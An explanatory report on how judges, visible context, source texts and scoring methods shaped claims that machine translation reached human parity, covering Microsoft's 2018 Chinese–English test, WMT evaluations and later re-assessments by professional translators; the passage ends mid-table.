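# How the choice of judge, context and source text decides whether AI output looks as good as human work

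## What a claim of human parity says and how the first ones were made

Human parity means that, on a given test, judges find no reliable difference in quality between a machine's output and professional human work. From 2018 onwards, some developers of machine translation systems reported this result. How much it means depends on who the judges were, what they could see, which texts they read and which human translations the output was compared with. This dependence is best documented in translation, because other researchers examined the early parity claims closely and ran the comparisons again.

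### The Microsoft test

In March 2018 a large team at Microsoft announced human parity for news translated from Chinese into English. Google had written in 2016 of "bridging the gap" between human and machine translation. The Microsoft team (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) went further by defining parity and testing for it in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*.

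They first defined parity intuitively, as the point when a bilingual person judges a machine's translation to be as good as a human's. That definition covers one judge and one sentence, so for a whole test they used a statistical one. Under it, a machine reaches parity if there is "no statistically significant difference" between the scores people give its translations and the scores they give the corresponding human ones. They also cautioned that a machine at parity need not be better than the translators and will still make mistakes. The result applies to one test set and one set of human translations, and may not hold for other languages or kinds of text.

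The material came from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a contest between systems and publishes the texts afterwards. Its 2017 set for this language pair has 2,001 sentences from news stories. The Microsoft team distrusted the English translations supplied with the set, so it paid an agency to translate the Chinese from scratch, with instructions not to use online translation engines. It also ordered a cheaper human version, in which people corrected the output of Google Translate (post-editing), and kept the original WMT translation as a third. The team compared these three human versions with six machine translations, making nine sets in all. The machine translations came from three variants of its own system, the winner of the 2017 contest, and the public translation services of Microsoft and Google.

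The judges were bilingual crowd workers, 15 in each round, who each worked for about two hours. For each item, a worker saw one Chinese sentence and one candidate English translation, with no surrounding text, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the candidate conveyed "the semantics of the source text". Three workers scored each item. The team mixed in deliberately damaged translations and discarded the scores of anyone who failed to rate the damaged ones lower.

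Some people use only the top half of a slider and others use all of it, so the team converted each score into the number of standard deviations it lay above or below that rater's own average. It averaged these figures for each system and then applied a rank-sum test, which checks whether one set of scores tends to be higher than another. The team grouped systems that the test could not separate at the 5 percent level and counted them as tied.

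In the pooled data from three rounds, with at least 1,827 assessments per system, Microsoft's best variant averaged 69.0 and the new human translation 68.5, a statistical tie. Microsoft's variant scored significantly higher than the other two human versions, the post-edited one (67.3) and the original WMT translation (62.1). Google's public service scored 54.1.

Those three pooled rounds all used the same sample of sentences, and Hassan and colleagues ran three more on fresh samples. In five of the six rounds, the human translation made from scratch had the highest standardised score, but its lead over Microsoft's best variant was never significant. On the last sample, the raw averages were 66.6 for the human and 65.2 for the machine. These results fit the team's definition of parity, although failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing there is none. The researchers also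 checked 500 of the system's sentences for errors and found wrong words in 7.6 percent, bad grammar in 6.3 percent and missing words in 5.5 percent.

This was careful work by the standards of the time. The developers had no access to the human translations they were competing with, and the team repeated the evaluation and released the translations and individual scores so that outsiders could check them. The publicity was less careful, and Microsoft's *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018), a post on the company's translation blog, said the system "can translate with the same accuracy as a human". A longer Microsoft announcement kept more of the limits. In it, Arul Menezes, who helped lead the project, described Chinese and English news as the "best-case situation" for data and resources, but the announcement also called the crowd workers "bilingual language consultants".

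### How raters score a translation

Raters can judge a translation on adequacy, which is how fully and correctly it conveys the meaning of the source, or on fluency, which is how natural and correct it reads in the target language, regardless of the source. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an adequacy error that good grammar would not fix: a machine translation into German of "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted" in which the chard has become lard. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) reprints a phrase with a fluency problem, "the crowd surging scene", which Microsoft's parity system produced where the human translator had "a chock-a-block crowd at the scene". A reader can understand both phrases, but only the human translator's is English that a person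 would write. Microsoft's slider question asked raters only about adequacy.

The slider method is called direct assessment. A rater scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100, and the organisers standardise each rater's scores. If a rater whose scores average 70, with a standard deviation of 25, gives the lard sentence 20, its standardised score is (20 − 70) / 25 = −2.

In pairwise ranking, the rater sees two translations of the same text and says which is better, with ties allowed. A rater would presumably prefer the translation with the "chock-a-block" crowd to the one with the "surging" crowd. A single ranking doesn't show how much better one translation is than the other, which Läubli and colleagues give as one reason direct assessment replaced pairwise ranking.

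Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, asks more of the rater. Trained annotators mark every error and label it with a type, such as terminology or style, and a severity. Weights then turn the marks into a score, and in the common version the formula is

score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors).

The lard sentence also has cabbages where the source has collards. An annotator who marked both words as major errors would give it −10. A passage twice as long with the same error rate gets twice the penalty.

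Error Span Annotation, or ESA, is a compromise between these methods. The annotator marks each faulty stretch of text as minor or major, without naming the type of error, and then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. The lard sentence scored 17, and a translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that used the German verb for putting something in scored 70. According to *Error Span Annotation*, annotating a segment with MQM costs up to ten times as much as with the version of direct assessment that WMT then used, mostly because MQM needs trained specialists and more of their time. ESA saves mainly by dropping the error types, as *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) points out.

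WMT has used most of these methods. It collected separate adequacy and fluency scores in 2006 and 2007, ranked systems against each other from 2008, and made direct assessment its official method in 2017. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) attributes the 2017 change to findings that adequacy and fluency ratings correlated strongly, which made it seem safe to ask only about adequacy. By 2024 the conference had switched to ESA. The task is also no longer limited to news. WMT (2026) describes it as spanning many domains and genres, and people still do the judging.

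### English to Czech at WMT 2018

A few months after Microsoft's announcement, the WMT organisers got a stronger result of the same kind. Their raters normally compared a system's output with the human translation, so they couldn't rate the human translation itself. For English to Czech, the organisers instead had raters compare translations with the English source, which let them rate the human translation alongside the systems' output. *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2018) reports that a system from Charles University in Prague scored 84.4 and the human translation 78.6, a significant difference. A system from the University of Edinburgh scored 79.8, which was a tie with the human translation.

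The organisers advised readers not to conclude that machines had equalled or passed human translators, even though the table appeared to show better than parity. They gave a page of reasons after the table.

They worried most visibly about the quality of the human translation, because raters had reported several ill-formed ones. Normally the human translation serves only as a reference for judging the systems, and a bad one does little harm because it affects every system about equally. When it is itself a competitor, its faults lower only the human score. The lack of context was another problem. The systems translated one sentence at a time and raters saw one sentence at a time, so a translator who had chosen a word to fit the previous sentence might get no credit for it.

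The origin of the text could also mislead a rater. Half of the test set was originally written in Czech, and WMT had commissioned English translations of it, which then served as the "source". If the translator into English dropped a detail, the original Czech text would seem to add information that the source lacked, and the rater would mark it down.

Bojar and colleagues also doubted the raters, whose training in translation they had not taken into account and who might miss subtle differences in, for example, verb forms. They worried too that the same person scored competing translations of one sentence close together, so a very good or very bad version might affect the score of the next. And they had only about 429 judgments per system, though they recommended 1,500. The small sample seems the weakest objection, since the gap reached statistical significance despite it. The poor references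 and the missing context are more serious because both put the human translator at a disadvantage. The organisers called the exercise a pilot and wrote that WMT would have to update its style of evaluation for languages with plenty of training data.

### Five choices in every test

The statistical definition of parity does not specify who gives the scores or what they look at. Anyone who runs such a test has to choose a judge, the context the judge sees, a source text, a human reference and a scoring rule. The two results of 2018 came from similar choices.

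| Choice | Microsoft, Chinese to English | WMT 2018, English to Czech |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Bilingual crowd workers, 15 per round | 17 annotators, with no requirement of training in translation |
| Visible context | One sentence at a time | One sentence at a time |
| Source text | News; half first written in Chinese, half translated from English | News; half first written in English, half translated from Czech |
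| Human reference | New translation from an agency | The test set's own translation, by professionals asked to be literal where possible |
| Scoring rule | Direct assessment of adequacy, then a rank-sum test | Direct assessment against the source, then a rank-sum test |

Readers outside the field could easily miss these details. In its coverage of the dispute, MIT Technology Review wrote that professional translators determine adequacy, but this was not true of either test.

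Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, and Läubli and colleagues re-evaluated Microsoft's released translations with different judges, context and source texts, and found the human translator ahead. The scoring method can also change the result. When Kocmi and colleagues compared methods on English to German translations from 2023, the human translation ranked alone at the top under MQM but in the second group under the version of direct assessment that WMT was using.

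### Why researchers accepted these practices

Experiments had supported the use of crowd workers. In *Fast, Cheap, and Creative*, Callison-Burch (2009) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, $9.75 in total to redo a set of rankings that experts had made for WMT the year before. A single worker agreed with the experts 41 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Five workers voting together agreed with them 53 percent of the time. When the more reliable workers' votes got more weight, agreement rose to about 58 percent, the same rate as between two experts. Bojar and colleagues report that a later comparison, at WMT in 2016, found correlations of 0.92 to 0.997 between system scores from the crowd and rankings by researchers.

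These are good numbers, but they compare the crowd only with Callison-Burch's experts. Those experts were computational linguists who build translation systems. The experiment showed that a crowd could replace such developers as judges, but it didn't show whether developers could replace translators.

The systems were also weaker and further apart in quality. Even in 2018, the German to English entries ranged from 42.7 to 79.9 on the 100-point scale. An attentive reader with no training can rank most entries in a field that wide. A high correlation across a 37-point range is therefore little evidence that the same readers can detect a half-point difference between a strong machine and a professional. Läubli and colleagues similarly warn that findings from the older systems may not apply to the newer ones.

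The checks on crowd workers had the same limitation. WMT damaged some translations on purpose and excluded workers who did not reliably score them lower. In a sentence of nine to fifteen words, for example, it replaced four consecutive words with a phrase from elsewhere in the test material. In 2018 only 37 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers passed, compared with 93 percent of the researchers who took the same checks. The filter was badly needed to remove people who were not reading, but someone could pass it without noticing a slightly wrong verb or a lost nuance.

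Judging single sentences made sense because the systems translated one sentence at a time and had no means of making a whole text coherent. Direct assessment also saved money, because the number of ratings grows only in proportion to the number of systems, while ranking systems against each other takes many more comparisons. WMT had 153 systems to judge in 2017 and 150 in 2018.

### Whether parity is the right notion

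Some critics would drop the term "human parity". *On “Human Parity” and “Super Human Performance” in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Poibeau, 2022) accepts that comparing people and machines is legitimate to some extent, but argues that the term misleads even when the test behind it is sound.

Part of the complaint is that the results cover only a few language pairs and mostly short, informative news, which a translator can render quite literally. Researchers state these limits in their papers, but the titles and headlines leave them out. Poibeau cites a 2019 WMT exercise on translating audit reports and agreements. Syntax and general clarity in the reports were as good as in the human translation or better. But even very good systems produced "practically useless translations" of the agreements, because none of them kept to the document's defined terms.

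Poibeau's deeper objection is that translation lacks a clear standard for winning, which such comparisons need to be meaningful. Go has fixed rules, so when a program beats the world champion, everyone can see who won. A text has many good translations, and when neither of two versions contains a clear mistake, it is hard to say what would make one the winner. Poibeau adds that human translators relate a text to the world as well as to itself, which machines could not do because they lacked knowledge of the world. Unlike the point about Go, this argument depends on the technology. It describes the systems of 2022, most of which worked sentence by sentence, so it is a poor basis for judging later ones.

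Parity is still a useful notion if it is tied to a test. Läubli and colleagues treat it as a null hypothesis, the default assumption that an experiment tries to reject. Here the assumption is that raters prefer neither the machine's version nor the human's. That claim can fail, and it did fail for Microsoft's translations once professional translators could read whole documents. A vaguer claim about quality would have been much harder to refute. Someone who agrees with Poibeau that translation has no winner can still accept this finding, since it concerns which version particular readers preferred under stated conditions.

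## Who judges: professional translators, crowd workers and researchers

The raters in both 2018 tests had to know two languages, but they didn't have to know how to translate. To find out whether this mattered, Toral and colleagues gave Microsoft's released translations to two professional translators and three researchers. Läubli and colleagues later reported the same experiment.

### Translators and researchers on the same sentences

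The material was 299 sentences from 41 news documents, all originally in Chinese. For each sentence, a rater saw the Chinese, the Chinese sentences just before and after it, and three English versions: the human translation Microsoft had ordered, and the outputs of Microsoft's parity system and Google Translate. The rater ranked the three versions, with ties allowed. The researchers were bilingual and worked in language technology but had no translation qualifications, much like many WMT judges.

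Each ranking of three versions gives three pairwise results, and the five raters produced 3,873 pairwise results in all. Toral and colleagues turned these into scores with TrueSkill, a method first built to rate online game players. It treats each comparison as a match, raising the winner's score and lowering the loser's, and it changes the scores more after an upset than after an expected result. It also tracks how uncertain each score is, so the team could check whether a lead was significant at the 5 percent level. The scores have no natural unit, and Läubli and colleagues concede that they can be hard to interpret.

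In the professional translators' rankings, the human version scored 2.247 and Microsoft's system 1.197, a significant lead. In the researchers' rankings, the scores were 1.324 and 0.940, a lead about a third as large and not significant. The researchers made more comparisons than the translators (2,088 against 1,785), so too little data doesn't explain the lack of significance. Both groups ranked Google Translate far behind.

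The translators agreed with each other more often, too. Toral and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of comparisons on which raters agreed, and P(E) is the share on which they would agree by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The translators scored 0.254 and the researchers 0.130. If chance alone produced agreement a third of the time, the translators would have agreed on about 50 percent of comparisons and the researchers on about 42 percent.

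The difference in kappa is also less reliable because much of it seems to have come from one researcher. That researcher stopped after 18 documents, so the calculation covers only those. When Toral and colleagues excluded that researcher and used all 49 documents the others had rated (the 41 plus eight originally in English), the figures were 0.265 and 0.196.

The five raters differed in more than training. One of the two translators was a native speaker of English, while all three researchers were native speakers of Chinese. A native speaker may notice more easily when an English sentence is slightly off, and the experiment can't separate that advantage from professional skill. Toral and colleagues acknowledge that having so few raters and only one language direction limits their conclusions.

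### What a translator notices

The professional translators marked down errors in the human translations that some of the researchers did not. In one sentence, the Chinese source described the makeover of a loft in Los Angeles. The human translator left out the loft, while Microsoft's system kept it. Both professionals ranked the human version below the machine's, but one of the three researchers rated the two equal. In another sentence, about an event at the city's central library, the human translator dropped the words for "downtown" and "history" and changed "viewers" to "participants". Both professionals again preferred the machine's version, but two of the researchers rated the two equal.

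Toral and colleagues take such cases as signs that non-experts are too tolerant of machine errors, but a human made the errors here. The cases do support the broader point that untrained raters overlook omissions and wrong words, whoever made them. If the professional's translation usually has fewer of these errors, overlooking them makes the machine translation look better by comparison.

In 2017 Sheila Castilho and colleagues compared how crowd workers and professional translators judged machine translations into 11 languages. According to Läubli and colleagues, the crowd workers gave higher scores than the professionals for both fluency and adequacy, and corrected very little. The proposed explanation was that people accept an awkward translation when they don't know how to repair it.

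The comparison came from TraMOOC, a European project to translate online courses. Slides by Moorkens and Georgakopoulou (2017), in *Recent Developments*, suggest that saving effort was another reason for the crowd's light editing. The organisers told both professionals and crowd workers to fix grammar, meaning and spelling and to leave style alone, so the instructions don't explain the difference. In an earlier TraMOOC test on four languages, professionals changed between 81 and 86 percent of the sentences from a neural system. But some crowd workers submitted blanks or random symbols, and others gave a translation a low score and then changed nothing. Those who gave low scores had evidently seen a problem and chosen not to fix it. The crowd's generous scores are therefore better evidence of missing expertise than its light editing is.

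### The 2020 WMT translations, rated again

Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google (2021) ran a far larger comparison in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They collected new ratings of translations from the WMT 2020 news task, covering 1,418 segments (mostly sentences or short passages) translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. Of the ten versions rated for each language pair, humans wrote three of the German and two of the English. Linguists produced one of those three German versions by rewording an existing translation as heavily as they could.

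Crowd workers scored the segments from 0 to 6, where 6 means perfect meaning and grammar. Six professional translators for each language pair used the same scale, and six others marked errors under MQM. Every rater could read the surrounding document. Each segment received one crowd rating and three ratings under each professional method. The professionals saw the versions without names and in random order.

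| Version | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German: best human | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| German: reworded human | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| German: best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| English: first human | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| English: second human | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| English: machine the crowd liked best | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
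| English: machine the professionals liked best | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |

For German, the professionals scored the best human translation only slightly lower than the crowd did, but they scored the best machine translation more than a point lower. The human lead grew from 0.20 to 1.21 points on the same scale. For Chinese to English, the crowd scored all ten translations between 4.83 and 5.11, ranking a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh. The professionals ranked both human translations above all eight machine translations.

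WMT's own results were different. Researchers and translators produced its German ranking, in which one ordinary human translation came fourth out of ten and the reworded one came last. Crowd workers produced its Chinese to English ranking, in which the only human translation they scored came last, and this ranking correlated negatively with the MQM ranking. Most of the automatic metrics that Freitag and colleagues checked came closer to the MQM ranking than WMT's human raters had.

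The contrast between WMT and MQM is more dramatic, but the raters weren't the only difference. The scales also differed, and for Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers compared each output with a human reference and never saw the Chinese. The 0–6 ratings isolate the effect of the rater much better, since both groups had the same texts, context and question. They still include differences that tend to come with professional raters, such as higher pay and perhaps more time. Each segment also had three professional ratings but only one from the crowd, though extra ratings make an average steadier and shouldn't move it by a point.

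In the study, professional translators who scored the versions and those who marked errors ranked them in nearly the same order, although their judgments of single segments correlated at only about 0.5. The human translations rose to the top mainly because professionals did the rating. Marking errors with MQM made the differences between versions easier to see.

Crowd workers ranked the reworded German translation fifth, behind two machine systems, while professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine system. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easy to check against the source. It takes more knowledge to see that a sentence with a quite different structure is still correct.

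Crowd workers in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* showed the same tendency on German to English texts from WMT 2022, ranking the human translation last both when they read the translations and when they heard them in a synthetic voice. This result covers only the workers who passed the quality checks, fewer than one in five. They too judged against a human reference, so a freer translation could lose points just for differing from it. WMT has since changed its procedures to prioritize professional translators.

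### Training or time

Professional raters usually work more slowly, and their pace may explain part of what they find. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), new raters reassessed English to Russian translations from WMT 2024. One group was made up of in-house assessors at Yandex, the Russian technology company, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but did not need a background in translation. They found 3.34 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 for WMT's raters, who used essentially the same ESA set-up. Thirteen professional translators using a more detailed error scheme found 4.66.

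Popov and colleagues conclude that choosing good annotators may matter more than choosing the protocol. But the median time per segment was 34 seconds for WMT's raters, almost two and a half minutes for the in-house assessors and more than six minutes for the translators. The number of errors found rose most between WMT's raters and the in-house assessors, and neither group had to be translators, so time and care seem a more likely cause than professional training.

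A related experiment gives a better estimate of what training adds. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had three professional linguists mark the errors in 600 translations. They treated the marks of two of them as the standard and checked everyone else against it:

| Rater | Share of the standard's errors found | Agreement on which of two translations is better |
|---|---|---|
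| Third professional | 46.8% | 75.3% |
| Untrained assessor, competing translations side by side | 39.3% | 68.0% |
| Untrained assessor, one translation at a time | 31.8% | 65.0% |
| WMT annotator | 12.3% | 42.7% |

The professional found 7.5 points more of the errors than an assessor who worked in the same way. The assessor gained the same amount from seeing the competing translations side by side, so on this measure a better layout helped as much as professional training. The WMT annotators marked very little, but about 62 percent of what they marked matched the professionals' marks, a higher share than any other group reached.

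Two professionals set the standard, which may favour a third who shares their habits. Even so, the third found less than half of what the first two had marked.

### Students and professionals on literary translation

Expertise should matter more in judging literature, where a translation can be free of errors and still be poor. Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, collected 188 paragraphs from classic and contemporary books written in English or German. They compared published human translations into English, German or Chinese with the output of nine machine systems. Four students of linguistics or translation and four experienced translators scored the translations from 0 to 6, with particular attention to style.

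The students scored the human translation above the strongest machines for 42.5 percent of paragraphs, and the professionals did so for 94.4 percent. Both groups gave the human translation the highest average score. Its lead over GPT-4o, the best machine, was 0.4 points among the students and 1.8 among the professionals.

Expertise does not explain the whole difference, because the same students did much better with an easier task. When Zhang and colleagues showed them only the four or five strongest versions and asked for the best and the worst, they preferred the human translation 82.1 percent of the time, which closed about three quarters of the gap with the professionals. The students could evidently see much of what the professionals saw, but their scores did not reflect it when they had to rate ten or more versions of every paragraph. The professionals had a lighter task because they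 scored only the strongest versions.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that experienced translators outperform machines. They count a method as adequate if it ranks the human translation first. The 94.4 percent therefore shows that professionals share this view, but it isn't independent proof of it. Most language pairs had a single professional rater. On paragraphs that both groups scored, a student's scores correlated with a professional's about as well as with another student's (0.359 and 0.346).

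The professional translators objected to counting errors, because a good literary translator sometimes leaves something out or shifts a meaning on purpose to make the passage work in the new language. A rater who follows a checklist would mark that as a mistake. This is perhaps the clearest case where expertise means knowing what a better version would be, since the rater has to recognise why the translator departed from the source.

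### How far raters agree

Raters also differed in a study by Freitag and colleagues, so the low kappa between the two translators in 2018 was not an accident of a small sample. The six German MQM raters each scored similar amounts of output from every system, but their average penalties ranged from 1.69 to 2.45. For Chinese to English, the range was 3.50 to 6.27. One German rater often marked phrases as awkward, while another hardly ever did. Such differences largely cancel out over many ratings. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking needs about 950 ratings per system for English to German and about 3,700 for Chinese to English.

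Newer data also shows low agreement between human judges. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but it also takes into account how far apart two scores are. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Agreement on human MQM scores from WMT 2023 was well below that, as was agreement on ESA scores from WMT 2025 for nearly all language pairs and kinds of text. The researchers, who work at Apple, doubt that the threshold is realistic for such a subjective task.

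They also checked whether annotators marked the same stretches of text, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. In the WMT 2023 data, agreement was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor errors, 0.19 for awkward style and zero for register, the level of formality. These annotators did not mark the same register faults, though translators may well be more sensitive to register than other people are. Low agreement matters more as machines improve, because Almaghout and colleagues expect minor errors to become the main difference between good systems. Agreement was above 0.90 for translations into Egyptian Arabic, where most outputs were in Modern Standard Arabic instead and annotators gave them zero.

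Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) revisits a 2021 data set of machine-written summaries. Crowd workers agreed with each other more (an alpha of 0.49) than experts did in their first round (0.41), though the experts reached 0.71 in a second round. The two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated. The crowd workers tended to give a summary similar scores for every quality, so they could agree while missing the distinctions they were supposed to judge. By the same reasoning, the translators' higher kappa in the 2018 experiment doesn't show that their ranking was correct.

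Agreement figures from very small studies need particular caution. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), a study of a language of northeast India, two trained evaluators reached a kappa of 0.67 and an untrained native speaker only 0.13. This is consistent with the case for training, but the study used only three people and 50 translations. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement (0.93) between two veteran interpreters on the quality of the language in five performances, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.27 to 0.99, so the true agreement could be poor.

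Judges described as "experts" are not always more accurate. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people can tell if "they" in a sentence means one person or several. Crowd workers who said they had expertise in English got 68.5 percent right, compared with 69.0 percent for those who did not. Local students with relevant training got 80.8 percent right, although English was not their first language. A study that recruits "experts" by asking people to tick a box may get people no more skilled than other crowd workers.

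### Possible bias against machines

Professional translators compete with the systems they judge and might mark machine output down for that reason. Hiding the names of the systems prevents this only if raters can't recognise a machine by its style. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* acknowledges a similar problem, since its raters knew some of the interpreters and might have recognised their voices. Neither Toral and colleagues nor Freitag and colleagues report asking raters which versions they thought were a machine's. The researchers who served as non-experts also had a stake in the results, because they worked in the field that builds such systems. Toral and colleagues leave open whether that affected the researchers' rankings.

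Still, most of the evidence is against a strong bias. In the examples of the loft and the library, the professionals were harder on the human translator than the researchers were. The German MQM marks are also hard to explain as prejudice. A hostile rater could most easily mark down awkward phrasing, but the machines lost only about twice as many points as the humans for that, and more than four times as many for mistranslation, which another bilingual reader can check. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports that readers also prefer human work.

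In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, the ranking of the human Russian translation depended on who judged it. Popov and colleagues converted the errors each group marked into MQM penalties. WMT's hurried raters gave the human translation the lowest penalty of the eight versions. The professional translators found far more errors in every version and ranked the human third, with a penalty of 9.38, behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 (9.27) and Dubformer (8.21). Both differences were statistically significant. In the professionals' overall scores, which weight fluency and accuracy equally, the human and Dubformer were practically level at 83.9. Raters determined to defend human translators would be unlikely to produce these results.

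## What the judge can see: sentences, documents, sound and images

Professional translators can also fail to tell a machine translation from a human one if they see too little of the text. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) showed this with Microsoft's released translations in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*. They used only professionals as raters and varied how much of each text they could read.

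### Single sentences and whole articles

The texts were Chinese news articles of about eight sentences each. Every article had two English versions, Microsoft's human translation and its system's output. Eight freelance translators, with 13.7 years of experience on average, each rated 50 whole articles and 104 single sentences in random order. They saw the two versions together and chose the better one or called a tie. Four also saw the Chinese and judged adequacy, while the other four saw only the English and judged fluency.

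The researchers also gave each rater five articles and 16 sentences in which they had shuffled most of the words in one version. Anyone who didn't prefer the intact version was probably not reading. The raters missed only one of 40 such articles and five of 128 sentences, each time by rating the two versions as tied. The researchers replaced one fluency rater who did badly on these checks.

| What raters judged | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
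|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

On adequacy, the professionals leaned towards the machine when they read single sentences, but towards the human when they read articles. On fluency, they preferred the human in both cases, though some of the machine's wins became ties when they read articles.

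The professionals in Toral and colleagues' experiment rated single sentences, but they worked through each article in order and saw the neighbouring Chinese sentences. This context may also help explain why they preferred the human version.

### Testing the change

Läubli and colleagues used a sign test, which leaves out ties and checks whether the remaining judgments differ from an even split. For single sentences, raters preferred the human version in 86 of 189 judgments, compared with 94.5 expected by chance (standard deviation 6.9). If raters had no preference, a result at least that uneven would occur 24 percent of the time. For whole articles, they preferred the human version in 104 of 178 judgments, compared with 89 expected by chance (standard deviation 6.7). A result at least that uneven would occur only about 3 percent of the time, so the preference is statistically significant.

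One significant result and one non-significant result don't prove that the two differ, however. The change itself needs a test, and the one that follows is the author's own calculation. The human share of the decided judgments rose from p₁ = 86/189 = 45.5 percent to p₂ = 104/178 = 58.4 percent. With p = 51.8 percent as the share in both sets together,

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/189 + 1/178)] ≈ 2.5.

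The change is significant at the 5 percent level, which requires a z above 1.96, if all the judgments are independent. But each rater made dozens of judgments, all shaped by that person's habits, so the 189 judgments carry less information than they would if each came from a different person. With about 95 sentence judgments per rater, a correlation of 0.01 between judgments by the same rater would nearly double the variance of the sentence figure.

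The raters also changed between the two conditions. All four adequacy raters contributed to the article figures, but only two to the sentence figures. The researchers dropped the other two's sentence judgments because they had read some of the articles that the sentences came from. If only the two raters counted in both conditions are included, the human share rises from 45.5 to 57.6 percent and z falls to 1.9. The share rose from 41.6 to 48.0 percent for one rater and from 50.0 to 71.4 percent for the other. Two raters who differ this much are too few to show how strongly translators in general react to context.

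Including the dropped judgments makes the rise smaller, from 50.7 to 58.4 percent (z = 1.7), as expected if reading the articles had already influenced those raters. The direction of the change is believable, but this experiment alone is weak evidence for its size.

### How a wrong sentence can look right

Läubli and colleagues' later paper includes an example from an article about a festival in a Hong Kong park. Microsoft's system translated the festival's name as "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. The human translator wrote "Ullam Cultural Festival" both times. Anyone who reads the two sentences together can see the mistake, but the second sentence alone is acceptable English, and a city could conceivably hold a Python festival.

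A rater who sees the Chinese source might catch the python error even in a single sentence. Fluency raters, who see only the translation, can't catch it that way, but with the whole article they can notice that the festival's name changes. In another article, about an app for getting parked cars moved, the human translator always called the app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation used three names, one of which replaced "WeChat" with "Twitter".

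Seeing the source can also make raters judge the machine more favourably. Läubli and colleagues had expected the machine to do best on fluency, which earlier studies had found to be the main strength of neural systems, but the fluency raters favoured the human more strongly than the adequacy raters did. One explanation they offer is that machine translations tend to be more literal. Three of the four adequacy raters were native speakers of Chinese, and English that follows the Chinese closely may have seemed more natural to them. The researchers are therefore wary of concluding that the machine's main strength is adequacy. If the explanation is right, hiding the source makes raters more sensitive to odd English and less able to notice that a fluent sentence is mistranslated.

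Errors that only context reveals were not very common. One of the researchers checked 150 sentences in context for the later paper and found such errors in 12 of the machine's sentences and six of the human translator's, a difference too small to be significant. One of the machine's sentences used "his family" for the family of a female Olympic shooter. But at the machine's rate of 8 percent, about half of all eight-sentence articles would contain at least one such error if the errors were spread at random.

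Whole articles may also favour the better translator because small advantages add up. If the human version is slightly better in most sentences, a rater who compares two articles sees a clearer difference than one who compares two sentences, even if no error depends on context. The experiment changed both what raters could read and how much text each verdict covered, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

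### The same Czech system a year later

WMT's 2019 evaluation separates the two effects better. Its raters scored some sentences alone and others in their original order within the document, and they also gave whole documents a single score. One of the systems for English to Czech was the Charles University system that had beaten the human translation in 2018. This time the human translation was significantly better. Läubli and colleagues give its lead, measured in standardised scores:

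| What raters scored | Human lead over the Czech system |
|---|---|
| Segments in isolation | 11–22% |
| Segments with the document visible | 24% |
| Whole documents | 39% |

Letting raters see the document added little to the upper end of the first range, while asking for one verdict on the whole document added much more. This suggests that the amount of text each verdict covers matters at least as much as the context raters can see. The comparison isn't exact, because a standardised lead also depends on how widely raters spread their scores, which may differ between documents and sentences.

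The human translation was ahead even on isolated segments, so context can't be the whole reason the 2018 result reversed. The texts and the human translations were also new, and WMT had stopped using source texts that were themselves translations.

Scoring whole documents also takes more reading. For articles of eight sentences, raters must read about eight times as much to produce the same number of scores, because each article yields one score instead of eight. The organisers found that a single score per document often left systems tied, and for English to Czech they based the official ranking on sentences scored in context.

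### Raters who saw the context and still chose the machine

*Transforming machine translation* (Popel, Tomkova and colleagues, 2020) reports a new test of the Czech system, CUBBITT, which its developers ran on the 2018 texts. They gave raters the surrounding document along with each sentence and asked for separate scores from 0 to 10 for adequacy, fluency and overall quality. Fifteen raters passed the quality checks and gave 7,824 scores on 53 documents. The table leaves out sentences that scored the same in both versions.

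| Raters and question | Machine better | Human better |
|---|---|---|
| Six non-professionals, adequacy | 52% | 26% |
| Six non-professionals, fluency | 26% | 48% |
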